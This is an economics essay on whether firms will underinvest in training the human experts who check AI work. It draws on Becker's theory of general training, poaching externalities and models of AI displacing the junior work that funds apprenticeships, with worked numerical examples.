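# Will firms underinvest in training the human experts needed to oversee AI?

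## Who checks AI work and what underinvestment would mean

An overseer of AI work is someone who knows a field well enough to judge whether an AI system's output in it is correct and fit for use. Software companies, hospitals and insurers rely on such people. The European Union's AI Act will also require organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, once its duties for those systems apply. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that the Act does not specify how people will maintain that competence once AI does the routine work. Today's overseers mostly learned their fields by doing that work. Whether employers will pay to train the next overseers is a new form of an old question in economics about who pays for skills that workers can take to another job.

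### Three overseers at work

At Google, AI generated about three-quarters of new code as of April 2026, and engineers approved it. The share was up from 25% in 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025, according to a statement by the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported in Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). The engineer's remaining work is mostly reading. Balahan and Seroter (2026), writing from inside Google in *Why Go is an Ideal Language for AI-Assisted Software Engineering*, explain that people read the generated code, clean it up, verify that it does what they wanted, and make the design decisions that need a wider view of the system than the AI has. According to Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) in *Managing the Human Fallback*, an engineer has to step in and do the work unaided when the code is wrong or insecure, the request falls outside anything the model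 has seen, or the assistant is unavailable.

The Google figure covers only that company's new code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) also cites a survey by Sonar, a maker of code-checking tools, in which 979 people estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. The two numbers cannot be combined into a share for the industry, because everyone in the survey already used AI at work and "assisted" is a looser test than "generated". By October 2026, Pichai no longer considered the percentage a useful measure even inside Google, which now tracks productivity and quality, according to Fraga's *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (2026). The share of code that AI writes also does not show how well people check it.

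In radiology, software marks places on a scan that may be disease. The radiologist judges each mark and also has to look for disease the software did not mark. Gan and Gan review research that found that people, including experts, miss problems an imperfect aid fails to flag and follow its wrong advice. Singh and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists made the opposite mistake. They gave AI predictions too little weight, so the predictions alone did not improve their performance on average.

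An insurance underwriter decides whether to take on a risk and on what terms. A model now scores the application, and the underwriter signs off on the decision. This makes the underwriter answerable for it, but protects no one unless the underwriter can recognise when the score does not fit the application, for example because a factory uses a process that was rare in the model's training data.

### Doing a task and judging it

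*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) separates two functions that most professional jobs combine. Execution produces a first version, such as code, a report or an estimate. Evaluation decides whether that version is correct and fit for use, and includes diagnosing, auditing, reviewing and approving. Gan scored all 19,265 task descriptions in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, by how much each task consists of execution. In a random sample of 200 tasks, the scores correlated 0.81 with the average rating of four human coders. This is reliable enough to measure the distinction across occupations, but the coders disagreed a good deal among themselves, and many individual tasks are hard to classify.

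When AI makes work easier to produce, the people who evaluate it immediately have more to check. In Gan's example, mechanical tests can check 20% of an organisation's output, and staff have time to check half of the remaining 80%, so 60% gets checked. If output doubles but staff numbers stay the same, the share drops to 40%. If mechanical tests can check everything, the share stays at 100% however much the AI produces. The number of overseers a field needs therefore depends heavily on how much of its checking machines can do reliably, including AI that checks other AI.

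People have usually learned judgment by doing the work themselves. *Borrowed expertise* (2026), a commentary from Brookings, the Washington research institute, gives the examples of a lawyer who spots the problem in a contract before reading it carefully and a radiologist who senses something wrong in an image before finding the lesion. Both worked through many cases unaided and had someone correct their mistakes. Employers could afford this training because routine entry-level work produces something of value while the person doing it learns. A junior analyst who writes a memo, for example, gets practice while producing something the firm needs. If the analyst relies heavily on AI, the memo looks no different, so a supervisor who sees only the memo cannot tell that the practice is missing.

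That account is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that it holds for AI across a whole profession. Gan describes the prediction that less execution by juniors now will mean fewer evaluators later as untested. Other kinds of training may also be able to replace routine work. Gan and Gan cite medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training, but they add that each task must be checked to see whether designed exercises reproduce the range of cases found in ordinary work. AI tutors are another possible substitute. The Brookings commentary accepts that a well-designed AI tutor could build expertise better than a human teacher, but objects that the systems people use simply give them answers. Its evidence for this is a professor's view of how students on campus behave, which is weak support for a claim about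 workplaces.

An organisation ultimately needs checking capacity, which is the ability of its people to detect specified errors in AI work, including when automated checks are missing. Gan and Gan give the example of a software team whose reviewers rely on an automated analysis service. Because the service works well, reviewers diagnose fewer changes unaided and lose practice. When the service fails, production continues because code can still compile without being scanned. A written policy assigns the review to experienced staff, but it does not show that they can still find the errors.

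Headcounts can mislead in the same way. Between 2024 and 2025, ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, more than doubled its list of reviewers while submissions rose by 59.8%. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews against each other and help reach decisions, grew by only 31.9%, so submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1.

### Who gains from training

Economists call training general if it teaches skills equally useful to other employers, such as reading a chest scan, and specific if it teaches skills useful only to the employer providing it, such as handling the quirks of one company's billing software. An overseer's judgment involves both kinds of skill, and writers on AI disagree about the proportions. Singh and colleagues treat the skill as portable, so part of the return on building it goes to the worker or another employer. The Brookings commentary stresses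 knowledge of how a particular firm handles its clients and problems, which no one can hire from outside. A firm has more reason to pay for an overseer's skill when more of it is specific to that firm.

Underinvestment means less training than firms and workers would provide if they counted everyone who gains from it. The gains they leave out are externalities, which are effects of a decision on people the decision-maker does not consider. The most relevant one for training is the poaching externality, the gain another employer gets from hiring a worker whose training it did not pay for. Training an overseer also benefits the patients, customers and members of the public who would have been hurt by an error the overseer catches.

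By that definition, a firm that refuses to pay for general training is not necessarily underinvesting. Gary Becker argued in 1962 that in a competitive labour market, trainees would pay for it themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn, then earn higher wages afterwards. If trainees can and do pay, the training still happens and the firm's refusal does no harm.

### Three reasons a firm might stop training

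Consider an insurer deciding whether to train a junior underwriter, with invented figures. Training costs $60,000, after subtracting the value of whatever useful work the trainee does along the way. (If AI has taken over the routine files, there is less of that work to subtract, and the same training costs the firm more.)

Suppose first that the training costs $60,000 and is worth $100,000: $50,000 to the insurer, $30,000 to the underwriter in higher pay later on, and $20,000 to rival insurers who may one day hire that underwriter. The combined gain would be $40,000, but the insurer alone would lose $10,000, so it does not train. It still wants overseers and would hire one whom somebody else had trained. A trainee who accepted $10,000 less in pay while learning would cover the insurer's loss, so the insurer forgoes the training only if the trainee cannot afford the pay cut or does not trust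 the promise of later reward.

Suppose instead that underwriters never change employers, so poaching is impossible. A trained underwriter would prevent errors costing $100,000, but $80,000 of that would fall on policyholders who discover too late that their cover was wrong. The insurer would save only $20,000 by spending $60,000 on training, so it does not train and is content with the overseers it has. Helping it retain staff would not change that decision, but making it pay the full cost of its errors would.

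Or suppose the insurer keeps all its staff and bears every loss itself, but a reliable automated check already catches most errors, so a trained underwriter would prevent only $15,000 in further losses. The insurer does not train, and this is not a market failure, because spending $60,000 to save $15,000 would be a waste no matter who paid.

An insurer that has stopped hiring juniors looks the same from outside whatever its reason, so the recent fall in junior employment in some AI-exposed occupations cannot by itself show whether firms are underinvesting. The Brookings commentary interprets that fall as a coordination failure, in which each firm sensibly saves money on juniors until the whole industry has no one left to promote or recruit. That may be right, but the argument assumes that the industry will still need similar numbers of senior staff, and it overlooks how the labour market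 might correct the shortage. As experienced people become scarce, their pay should rise, which gives beginners a reason to accept low wages and firms a reason to train them. Singh and colleagues' model adds a second correction, in which firms that cannot compete for staff on pay may compete by offering jobs that build skill. Both corrections are slow when an expert takes ten years to develop. They also do little where errors harm people outside the firm, because no firm is trying to hire the missing overseers.

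### Telling the explanations apart

If firms want overseers and cannot find them, the pay of experienced staff should rise relative to everyone else's, vacancies should stay open, and employers should complain of losing people they have trained. If firms want few overseers, little of this should happen. But pay cannot show whether firms want few because their customers bear the losses or because machines do the checking well.

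Identifying underinvestment requires measuring how well staff catch errors. A tester plants known errors in AI work, asks staff to find them with and without the automated tool, and traces who would have borne the harm from those they missed. Gan and Gan propose repeating such tests over time, alongside records of how much practice staff get. If the need for overseers has really shrunk, few harmful errors should get through, even counting days when the tool is down. A poor score without the tool doesn't necessarily indicate underinvestment, because in their model even an organisation that bears all the harm of its errors may let unaided skill decline when the automated check is good enough. Comparing firms can also help. If firms facing heavier liability train more, that suggests the others are not accounting for harm to outsiders. If firms with few rivals nearby train more, poaching is the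 more likely reason the others train less.

The main obstacle is the delay before effects appear. In Gan's model, a fall in the number of beginners does not reduce the number of senior evaluators until the missing cohort would have reached seniority. The pay of experienced staff and the errors they let through today therefore largely reflect training from years ago. Hiring and enrolment figures change early, but they fit all three explanations.

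Several kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the question. Economic theory predicts when firms or workers would pay for portable skills, and what changes when AI takes over junior work or gets better at checking. Experiments and clinical studies test whether people who work with AI learn less or lose skills they had. Employment and enrolment records show how many people are entering a field, and employer surveys show what training costs and how often trained staff leave. Evaluations of levies, subsidies, hiring quotas and repayment contracts come closest to directly testing whether firms were underinvesting, because they record what employers did when a policy changed the price of training. Some professions have faced a version of this problem before. American regulators, for example, bar airline pilots from serving on an aircraft type unless they have made at least three takeoffs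 and landings in it within the previous 90 days. This keeps pilots in practice whether or not the airline would have chosen to pay for it.

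## Standard theory of who pays for skills any employer can use

In 1912 the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou argued that firms would train too little because trained workers can quit and take their skills elsewhere, according to *Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999), a survey of theories of training. Fifty years later, Becker replied that trainees will pay for general training themselves. Much of the work since then has asked when trainees can pay, and why firms so often pay instead.

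Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* that investors count only the part of a return that comes back to them. He called this part the private net product and the whole return the social net product. One of his examples was a tenant farmer whose lease gives no compensation for improvements. When the lease ends, the landlord gets whatever the farmer has added to the land, so the farmer invests too little in the last years and may even exhaust the soil. An employer that pays for training is in a similar position, because workers own their skills and take them along when they leave.

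### Why trainees pay in a competitive market

Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, agreed that firms cannot profit from general training in a competitive labour market. If a hospital's training makes a doctor worth $30,000 a year more to every hospital, other hospitals will bid up to $30,000 a year more for that doctor. The first hospital has to match those offers, so it keeps none of the return.

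The doctor gets all of it, and so has a reason to bear the whole cost by accepting lower pay while learning. Becker wrote this as

W₀ = MP′₀ − C

where W₀ is the wage during training, MP′₀ is what the trainee could have produced by simply working, and C is the full cost of the training, including teaching, materials and the output lost while the trainee learns. Someone who could produce 50 and whose training costs 20 earns 30 for the time being. Afterwards the wage equals the worker's higher output, at this firm or any other.

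A firm that has not paid for the training loses nothing when the worker leaves. Becker thought it misleading to compare training with research, because imitators can take an invention that a firm cannot patent or hide, but nobody can use a skill without the consent of the person who has it. In Pigou's terms, the worker is both tenant and landlord. Pigou wrote that only this arrangement closes the gap completely, but he added that small farmers who own their land often struggle to raise money for large improvements. Trainees can have the same difficulty.

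Becker argued only that companies won't pay for general training. Popular accounts often misstate this conclusion. For example, Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* credits him with finding that companies underinvest in general training because rivals can poach the people they train.

Becker's main example of an employer that ignored this logic was the American military, which paid for training in flying and machine repair but then paid its skilled staff less than civilian employers offered. As a result, it found recruits easily but struggled to keep them. When Becker was writing, well over 90% of American commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces. A private firm with the same policy would attract too many trainees and keep too few of them once trained.

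For specific training, by contrast, Becker expected the firm and the worker to share the cost and the return, with the firm paying a larger share the more specific the training is. A firm that paid for all of it would lose its investment if the worker quit, and a worker who paid for it would lose theirs if the firm laid them off.

Some careers fit his account of general training well. Acemoglu and Pischke mention securities brokers, who often hold business degrees but earn close to the minimum wage until they get their professional certification.

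### What stops trainees from paying

A trainee who will earn far more later still has to live on the lower wage now. Borrowing would solve this, but lenders cannot easily tell which trainees will succeed or how hard they will work. In *Investment in Human Capital*, Becker (1994) accepted that this could reduce training. He attributed any shortfall to ignorance or to workers' difficulty financing investment in themselves, and preferred to address these problems directly through loan insurance, subsidies and better information.

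In a competitive labour market, firms will not pay for training in skills any employer can use, even when trainees have no money to pay for it themselves. *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) proves that if trainees cannot contribute to the cost and firms must pay trained workers the full value of their output, no training happens, however large its benefit, because firms cannot recover what they spend.

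Minimum wages and union contracts can also prevent young workers from accepting starting pay low enough to cover the cost of their training, as *Do Employers Share the Costs and Benefits of General Training?* (1988) points out. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Some American studies found less training where the minimum wage was more binding. Acemoglu and Pischke followed low-paid young Americans between 1987 and 1992, when the federal government and several states raised their minimum wages, and found no fall in training. They also question a 1998 study that reported a large negative effect. Taken literally, its estimate would mean that California's minimum wage eliminated about four times as much training as the affected workers would otherwise have had.

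Most future lawyers, doctors and programmers earn well above the minimum wage, so company pay scales are more likely to prevent them from accepting lower pay in return for training. Singh and colleagues describe how salary bands, norms of internal fairness and comparisons with market rates standardise pay for similar roles. A firm that pays all its first-year analysts the same would find it awkward to offer one of them less money in exchange for more teaching.

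Much of this training consists of advice, practice and time with an experienced colleague, which nobody can write into a contract. This may be the hardest obstacle to remove. A firm can promise the training in return for a low wage and then keep the trainee on ordinary work, and a court would struggle to decide whether the firm had kept its promise. Reputation is a weak safeguard, because outsiders rarely see how a firm trains people, and a trainee's later earnings also depend on talent and effort. Malcomson, Maw and McCormick (2000) conclude in *General Training by Firms, Apprentice Contracts, and Public Policy* that workers will not pay for general on-the-job training if they cannot enforce the contract.

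Germany reduces this problem for apprentices. Firms must follow a set curriculum, works councils inside the firm monitor the training, and outside boards examine the apprentices at the end. A junior underwriter who takes a pay cut because a manager has promised "plenty of time with the senior team" has no such protection.

### Why firms often pay anyway

Many firms do pay for general training. American temporary-help agencies teach clerical workers to type and use common software, and pay all the monetary costs, although the workers have no obligation to stay. Using conservative assumptions, Acemoglu and Pischke estimate that large German firms spent at least about 7,500 marks a year on each apprentice in the early 1990s, after subtracting the value of the apprentice's work. Consulting firms pay new graduates substantial salaries during classroom training. Becker's model of a competitive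 market can explain these cases only if the skills are less portable than they look or the trainees are accepting less than they could earn elsewhere.

Acemoglu and Pischke use wage compression, where pay rises less than output as skill increases, to explain why firms pay for training in such skills. Suppose an untrained worker produces 50 and earns 45, because changing jobs is hard enough that the worker will stay for slightly less than full value. The firm keeps 5. If training raises output to 90 and pay to 85, the firm still keeps 5 and has no reason to provide it. If training raises pay only to 60, the firm keeps 30, and it would be willing to spend up to 25 on the training if it were sure the worker would stay. Being able to underpay workers therefore doesn't give a firm a reason to train them unless the gap between output and pay grows with skill.

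In their model, a firm that bears all the cost keeps adding training until

c′ = (1 − β)(1 − q)(f′ − v′)

Here c′ is the cost of a little more training, f′ is the output it adds, and v′ is the amount it adds to what the worker could earn elsewhere. β is the share of the difference between output and outside pay that the worker gets in wage bargaining, and q is the chance that the worker and firm separate. If outside pay rises as fast as output, the right-hand side is zero and the firm does not train. The best amount of training for society is where c′ equals f′. The firm normally provides less than this because some of the return goes to the worker and the firm loses some when the worker leaves.

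Pay can lag behind skill for several reasons. Searching for a job or a replacement takes time and money, so the firm and the worker bargain over what they would lose by separating, and the firm gets a share of the extra output from a more skilled worker. Other employers may also be unable to see what the worker has learned or how able the worker is. Acemoglu and Pischke modeled the second case in 1998. In their model, the current employer finds out which trainees are good and lays off the weak ones. Other employers cannot tell a good worker who quit from a weak one who was laid off, so they offer both less than a good worker is worth. The current employer can therefore keep its best workers for less than they are worth.

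General and specific skills can also reinforce each other. Knowing how to use a piece of software is more valuable to someone who understands what their own department is trying to do. Part of that value disappears when the person changes employer, so rivals offer less for the general skill than it is worth to the current employer. The economist Margaret Stevens argued in 1994 that most skills are neither wholly general nor wholly specific, so only a limited number of firms compete for any particular trained worker. These firms can pay the worker less than the worker produces, so they may also find it worth paying for training.

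There is some direct evidence that pay lags behind productivity. *Do Employers Share the Costs and Benefits of General Training?* examined jobs that reportedly taught skills useful at other firms. It found that productivity, net of training costs, grew on average four to five times as fast as pay during the first two years. Part of the difference, but not all of it, arose because the skills were less portable in practice than reported.

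Wage compression can increase or reduce the total amount of training. If the trainee cannot pay, more compression increases training, because only the firm's incentive matters. If the firm and trainee can agree in advance on both the wage and the training, more compression makes the firm pay a larger share but reduces the total. The total falls because the two together lose more of the return if the worker later moves to an employer who also pays less than the worker's skills are worth.

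### A worked example of the poaching externality

If training raises a worker's output by more than their pay, the firm that trains them can profit, but so can the next employer, which paid nothing for the training. Suppose training costs 20 and raises a worker's later output by 40 at any firm, while their pay rises by 15. Whoever employs the worker then keeps 25. A firm that was certain to keep the worker would train them, because it would spend 20 to gain 25.

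Now suppose there is a 40% chance that the worker leaves as soon as the training ends. The firm then has a 60% chance of keeping 25, which is worth 15 on average. Since training costs 20, the firm would lose 5 on average, so it doesn't train the worker. Society misses out on a net gain of 20, because the worker would have produced 40 more at either this firm or the next. On average, the worker would have gained 15, the training firm would have lost 5, and the next employer would have gained 10, which is the poaching externality.

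If the trainee could pay 5, or accept 5 less in wages, the firm would break even and the trainee would still come out 10 ahead. The figures change as follows when the chance of the trainee leaving is different.

| Chance of leaving | Firm's expected return | Payment needed from trainee | Next employer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| 40% | 15 | 5 | 10 |
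| 60% | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 80% | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 17.5 | 22.5 |

If the trainee's chance of leaving is at most 20%, the firm pays for the training itself, even though a rival may benefit. Between 20% and 80%, training happens only if the trainee contributes, so whether it happens depends on obstacles such as low savings or a fixed starting salary. Above 80%, the firm would need the trainee to contribute more than the 15 they stand to gain, so they cannot reach a deal. A public subsidy of 5 would let the training go ahead at a 40% chance of leaving. At 10%, the subsidy would be wasted because the firm would have trained anyway.

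In Becker's competitive market, pay rises by the full 40. The next employer then gains nothing from the training and the firm that trained the worker loses nothing if the worker leaves, so the chance of leaving doesn't matter. The trainee pays 20 and gains 40. Poaching does harm in this example because employers keep part of the return, and the harm grows with turnover. Surveys of how often trained staff leave and how much firms spent on training them can show roughly where an industry falls in the table.

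Turnover differs greatly between countries. Acemoglu and Pischke cite studies in which the typical American man had held six jobs after ten years of work, while the typical German man had held one or two. In these studies, young Germans were also much more likely than young Americans to receive formal training. This fits the example, but turnover may not be the cause of the difference in training, because the two countries also differ in their schools, unions and regulation of apprenticeships.

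### Whether poaching has to reduce training

The example treats the next employer's 25 as a windfall. In *Does Poaching Distort Training?*, Moen and Rosén (2004) dispute this, along with the argument by Stevens and others that poaching must reduce training whenever firms pay people less than they produce. In their model, some firms are good at training people and others are better at using experienced staff, so changing jobs is useful and talent would be wasted without poaching. Moen and Rosén (2002) set out the model at greater length in a discussion paper.

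Recruiting also costs money in this model. An employer profits from hiring a trained worker, but firms keep opening vacancies until that profit only just covers the cost of finding someone. Firms advertise separately for each skill level and compete for better-trained workers with higher pay and quicker job offers, so the worker captures the extra value of being better trained and the next employer gets no windfall. An earlier model by Acemoglu reached the opposite result. Moen and Rosén argue that this was partly because workers of all skill levels in that model looked for jobs in the same pool, where the less skilled got in the way of the more skilled.

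Training then reaches the best level for society as long as each firm and its worker can act in their joint interest. Moen and Rosén describe several contracts that would achieve this. The firm can commit to paying experienced workers their full output while trainees bear the cost of training, as in Becker's account. It can also sell the job to the worker at the start, or charge a fee for quitting equal to the profit it would lose. In the worked example that fee would be 25, so the firm would receive 25 whether the worker stayed or left, and it would train. Only a rival with a much better use for the worker could afford to cover the fee, so other rivals would stop trying to hire them. Training repayment contracts used in practice are usually a cruder version of this idea.

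If firms instead can neither commit to future pay nor charge a fee, they are tempted to hold down trained workers' wages and accept that some will leave. Too many leave, and training tends to fall below the ideal level. Moen and Rosén conclude that a simple training subsidy would still reduce welfare, because firm and worker already choose the right amount of training given how often people leave. The problem is the excessive turnover. Later work partly supports them. *Productivity Spillovers through Labor Mobility in Search*, which models firms that acquire a rival's knowledge by hiring its staff, also finds that inefficiency requires both costly job search and an inability to commit to future wages. Lentz and Roys (2023), in *Training and Search On the Job*, show that general training can be efficient no matter how hard it is to change jobs.

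These results refute the claim that poaching always causes underinvestment. They are a weaker argument against subsidies in practice, because Moen and Rosén assume throughout that the firm and trainee can agree on the amount of training that is best for them jointly. In the worked example with a 40% chance of leaving, the two would agree that the trainee pays 5. A trainee with no savings, a fixed starting salary or no faith in the firm's promises cannot make that agreement, and the combination of poaching and the trainee's inability to pay prevents the training.

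Their measure of welfare also counts only what firms and workers produce and spend. It leaves out the harm that errors do to outsiders, such as an insurer's policyholders, and no contract between insurers and underwriters would make them take that harm into account.

### How general an overseer's skills are

One of Becker's examples of general training was a doctor's hospital internship, and much of an overseer's judgment is similarly useful to other employers. Silicon Continent gives the examples of noticing that an unusual business structure needs its own contract language and spotting a subtle security flaw in AI-written code. Any law firm or software company could use these abilities. A skill can be general even if it is useless outside one industry, and Acemoglu and Pischke give the example of operating a printing press. Similarly, only insurers need an underwriter who can judge the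 fire risk of a chemical plant, but many insurers could employ one.

Who pays depends on what other employers will offer for the skill, which varies between kinds of overseer. Radiologists have qualifications that any hospital can check. In a city with many hospitals, their pay should follow their skill fairly closely, so in theory trainees will bear much of the cost of training. If a region has only one hospital and radiologists are unwilling to move, the same skill is nearly specific to that hospital, which then has more reason to pay for the training. Becker made this point about employers that face no competition for staff.

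Code reviewers are harder for outsiders to judge. Another company can see how long someone has worked as an engineer, but it cannot easily see how many faulty changes that person has caught. AI may make this worse, since a portfolio of good code no longer shows that its author could have recognised bad code. A reviewer's general skill is also most useful when combined with knowledge of a particular company's systems. For both reasons, rivals are likely to offer less than a good reviewer is worth to the present employer, which gives that employer some incentive to train reviewers. A rival that does hire a good reviewer may also pay less than the reviewer is worth to it.

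Certificates for overseers, based for example on how many planted errors a person finds, would therefore have mixed effects. Trainees could check that they were getting the training they paid for, and could prove their skill to the next employer. But their pay would follow their skill more closely, so the firm that trained them would keep less of the return. Acemoglu and Pischke note that certification can reduce training by firms for this reason. Certification would help most in occupations where trainees can afford to pay for their own training.

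## Models of AI taking over the junior work that pays for training

The worked example in the last section left out the useful work that trainees do while they learn. Suppose again that training costs 20, raises later output by 40 and pay by 15, and that the trainee has a 40% chance of leaving as soon as it ends. The firm's expected return is 15, so it would lose 5. Now suppose that during training the trainee also does routine work worth 10 more than the wage. The training then costs the firm only 10, so the firm provides it.

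If AI can do the routine work just as well, the firm gets that work whether or not it has a trainee. Training would again cost the firm 20 for an expected return of 15, so it stops training, and society again misses out on a net gain of 20. The two problems behind this loss, poaching and the trainee's inability to pay, existed before AI, but the surplus from junior work had been large enough to make up for them.

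The firm stops training before AI has taken all the junior work, because its profit from training was only 5. Firms with high turnover stop first. With the surplus, a firm trains if the chance that the trainee leaves is at most 60%, but without it the limit is 20%. AI may also change what an expert is worth, as in the last two rows below.

| Situation | Training cost after junior work | Firm's expected return | Does the firm train? | Net gain to society from training |
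|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees do the routine work | 10 | 15 | Yes | 30 |
| AI does the routine work | 20 | 15 | No | 20 |
| AI also makes experts more productive (output up 60, pay up 20) | 20 | 24 | Yes | 40 |
| AI also does much of the experts' work (output up 16, pay up 6) | 20 | 6 | No | −4 |

In Silicon Continent, Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, calls the loss of junior work the "AI-Becker problem". A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, which covers the associate's salary and training. If AI reviews the contracts, that income disappears. Garicano concludes that firms will underinvest in training because juniors no longer create value. The second row of the table fits his conclusion, but the last row does not, although juniors produce nothing in either case. Losing the junior work raises the true cost of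 training, so some training that used to be worthwhile no longer is.

Garicano also describes a "supervision threshold", the level of skill at which a person can direct and correct AI. People below it compete with AI at tasks such as drafting standard contracts, while people above it can use AI to do far more work than before. Employers therefore have to train beginners to that level before they are much use, and the threshold rises as AI improves.

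### One expert and one novice

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, turn this idea into a model of a single career. They find that training is sure to remain at least as profitable for the employer as it was before AI if a fully trained person produces more than *e* (about 2.718) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

It comes from an earlier model of apprenticeship without AI, in *Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017). A novice with no money wants to learn what an expert knows. The novice can leave at any time with whatever they have learned, and neither side can enforce a promise to pay later. The novice therefore stays only while there is more to learn, so the expert teaches gradually and keeps everything the novice produces in the meantime.

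A simplified version, in which output rises in step with knowledge, shows where e appears. Let X be the yearly output of a fully trained person, T the length of the training in years and r the rate at which both sides discount the future. A novice who leaves at time t, when they can produce x(t) a year, has future output worth x(t)/r. A novice who stays earns nothing until T and then has output worth X/r. The expert wants the novice to be as productive as possible without having a reason to leave, so the expert teaches just fast enough that the two options are equal:

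x(t) = X e^(−r(T − t))

The novice's output during training is then worth T·X·e^(−rT) to the expert, valued at the start of training. Longer training gives the expert more years of output, but the novice has to begin with less knowledge. The best length for the expert is T = 1/r, at which the novice starts with an output of X/e, about 37% of the full amount. The expert has to teach the knowledge needed for that initial output for free, and the novice works in exchange for the rest.

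Suppose AI can do the work of anyone whose output is below some level a, so a novice whose output is below a contributes nothing. If a is less than X/e, the expert loses nothing, because the expert was already teaching that part for free. If a is above X/e, the expert has to start the novice at a and has less knowledge left to sell. Training then lasts ln(X/a)/r years and is worth a·ln(X/a)/r to the expert. The figures below assume a graduate who produces 100 a year and a discount rate of 10%.

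| Output needed to outperform AI | Graduate's output as a multiple of this | Length of training in years | Value of training to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36.8 or less | 2.72 or more | 10 | 368 |
| 50 | 2 | 6.9 | 347 |
| 70 | 1.43 | 3.6 | 250 |
| 90 | 1.11 | 1.1 | 95 |

A ratio above e is enough to keep training profitable, but training can also be profitable below e. At a ratio of 2, the expert loses only about 6% of the value. But hiring and onboarding a novice also costs something, and if it costs 300, the expert stops training somewhere between the second and third rows. AI can also make training more valuable by raising the graduate's output. If the novice needs an output of 70 to outperform AI, but AI raises the graduate's output from 100 to 180, the ratio is 2.57 and training is worth 661, more than before AI.

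In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes this as a race between a floor and a ceiling. In a law firm, associates who begin with more advanced work can bill more from the start, but they finish training sooner, so the partners profit from them for less time. Rayo would like universities to bring graduates above the floor before they start work. In the simplified version, this would save the employer the cost of getting them there but would not widen the gap between floor and ceiling, which is the source of the employer's earnings.

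Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* that the model has no externality. Whether training happens depends only on what the expert and the novice can gain from each other. Training that would have been worth its cost can still end, because the novice may gain a great deal from it but have no way to pay. Shorter training is not a loss in itself, however. Garicano and Rayo (2017) found that such apprenticeships last inefficiently long because the expert holds back knowledge to keep the novice working. As long as the expert is still willing to train novices, AI may simply let them finish earlier.

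### Learning from weaker experts

Automation can damage the supply of expertise even if every novice still finds a job. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, reaches this result with a model of whom novices work for. People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. A novice ends up with the same skill as the expert they worked for. The best experts each train several novices, so their skill spreads, while the weakest experts cannot afford to hire anyone.

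Novices compete to work for the best experts by accepting lower pay. They would pay for a place with the very best, but they have no savings and cannot borrow against their future earnings, so pay cannot fall below zero. The best experts therefore do not receive the full value of the skill they pass on, and they replace a novice with a machine whenever this raises their output today. The novice then goes to a weaker expert, learns less and later becomes a weaker mentor. This is a market failure because the novice's lost future income may exceed the expert's gain from the machine.

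In the long run, output grows by this factor from one generation to the next:

1 + g = (N − I)^θ

N is the number of routine tasks in a production process and I is the number that machines do, so each expert hires N − I novices. θ is larger when exceptionally skilled people are more common. If AI takes over another Δ tasks, the growth factor falls to (N − I − Δ)^θ.

In Ide's numerical illustration, automation cuts the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2, θ is 0.5, and machines are twice as productive as novices. Growth falls from 30% to 10% per period, and Ide's discount rate implies that a period is ten years. Output jumps by 68% at first, partly because the novices whom the best experts no longer hire become available to additional experts, who can then produce. About thirty years later, output drops below what it would have been without automation. The total value of present and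 future output falls by about 17%, before counting the cost of the extra machines. Ide chose these figures to illustrate the mechanism, so they are not forecasts.

In a version of the paper from September 2025, Ide estimated the size of the effect with a different account of learning. Each routine task there brings the novice into contact with another expert, chosen at random. The novice takes on the best skill they encounter, unless an idea of their own is better. The growth factor per generation becomes

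1 + g = (L + ν)^θ

where L is the amount of routine work a novice does and ν is society's capacity to come up with new ideas independently. When pay is at its floor of zero, L equals ρ/c, where ρ is the cost of having a machine do a task and c measures how quickly supervision becomes harder as experts delegate more. Cheaper machines therefore mean less work for novices and slower growth.

Ide estimates the loss at between 0.05 and 0.35 percentage points of annual growth, depending on how much entry-level work AI takes over. Round figures that are not Ide's give nearly the same range. If θ is 0.25, a generation lasts 25 years and normal growth is 2% a year, the yearly exponent is 0.25/25 = 0.01. Automation that reduces L + ν by 5% then lowers the yearly growth factor from 1.02 to 1.02 × 0.95^0.01, a loss of 0.05 points. A 30% reduction lowers it by 0.36 points.

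These annual losses are smaller than the gains economists expect from AI, but in the model they never end. Ide cites estimates from 2023 and 2024 that AI would directly add between 0.68 and 3.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years. The lowest estimate would raise output by about 7% in total. A permanent loss of 0.35 points a year would cancel that gain in about twenty years, while a loss of 0.05 points would take more than 130. The loss estimates assume that good practice is still held and passed on mainly by people. In the same version, Ide accepts that AI assistants may give less skilled workers some of the benefit of expertise they never acquired.

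The assumed wage floor creates the market failure, but it is hard to take literally. Ide notes that the consulting firm McKinsey accepts only 0.6% of applicants and Boston Consulting Group only 1%, as the model would predict for the best mentors. But such firms also select for ability, and they pay new graduates far more than zero. Ide answers that very long hours can reduce the effective reward to almost nothing. The rigid pay scales described in the last section may be a better defence, because they stop an analyst from accepting lower pay in exchange for a better mentor, just as a floor of zero would.

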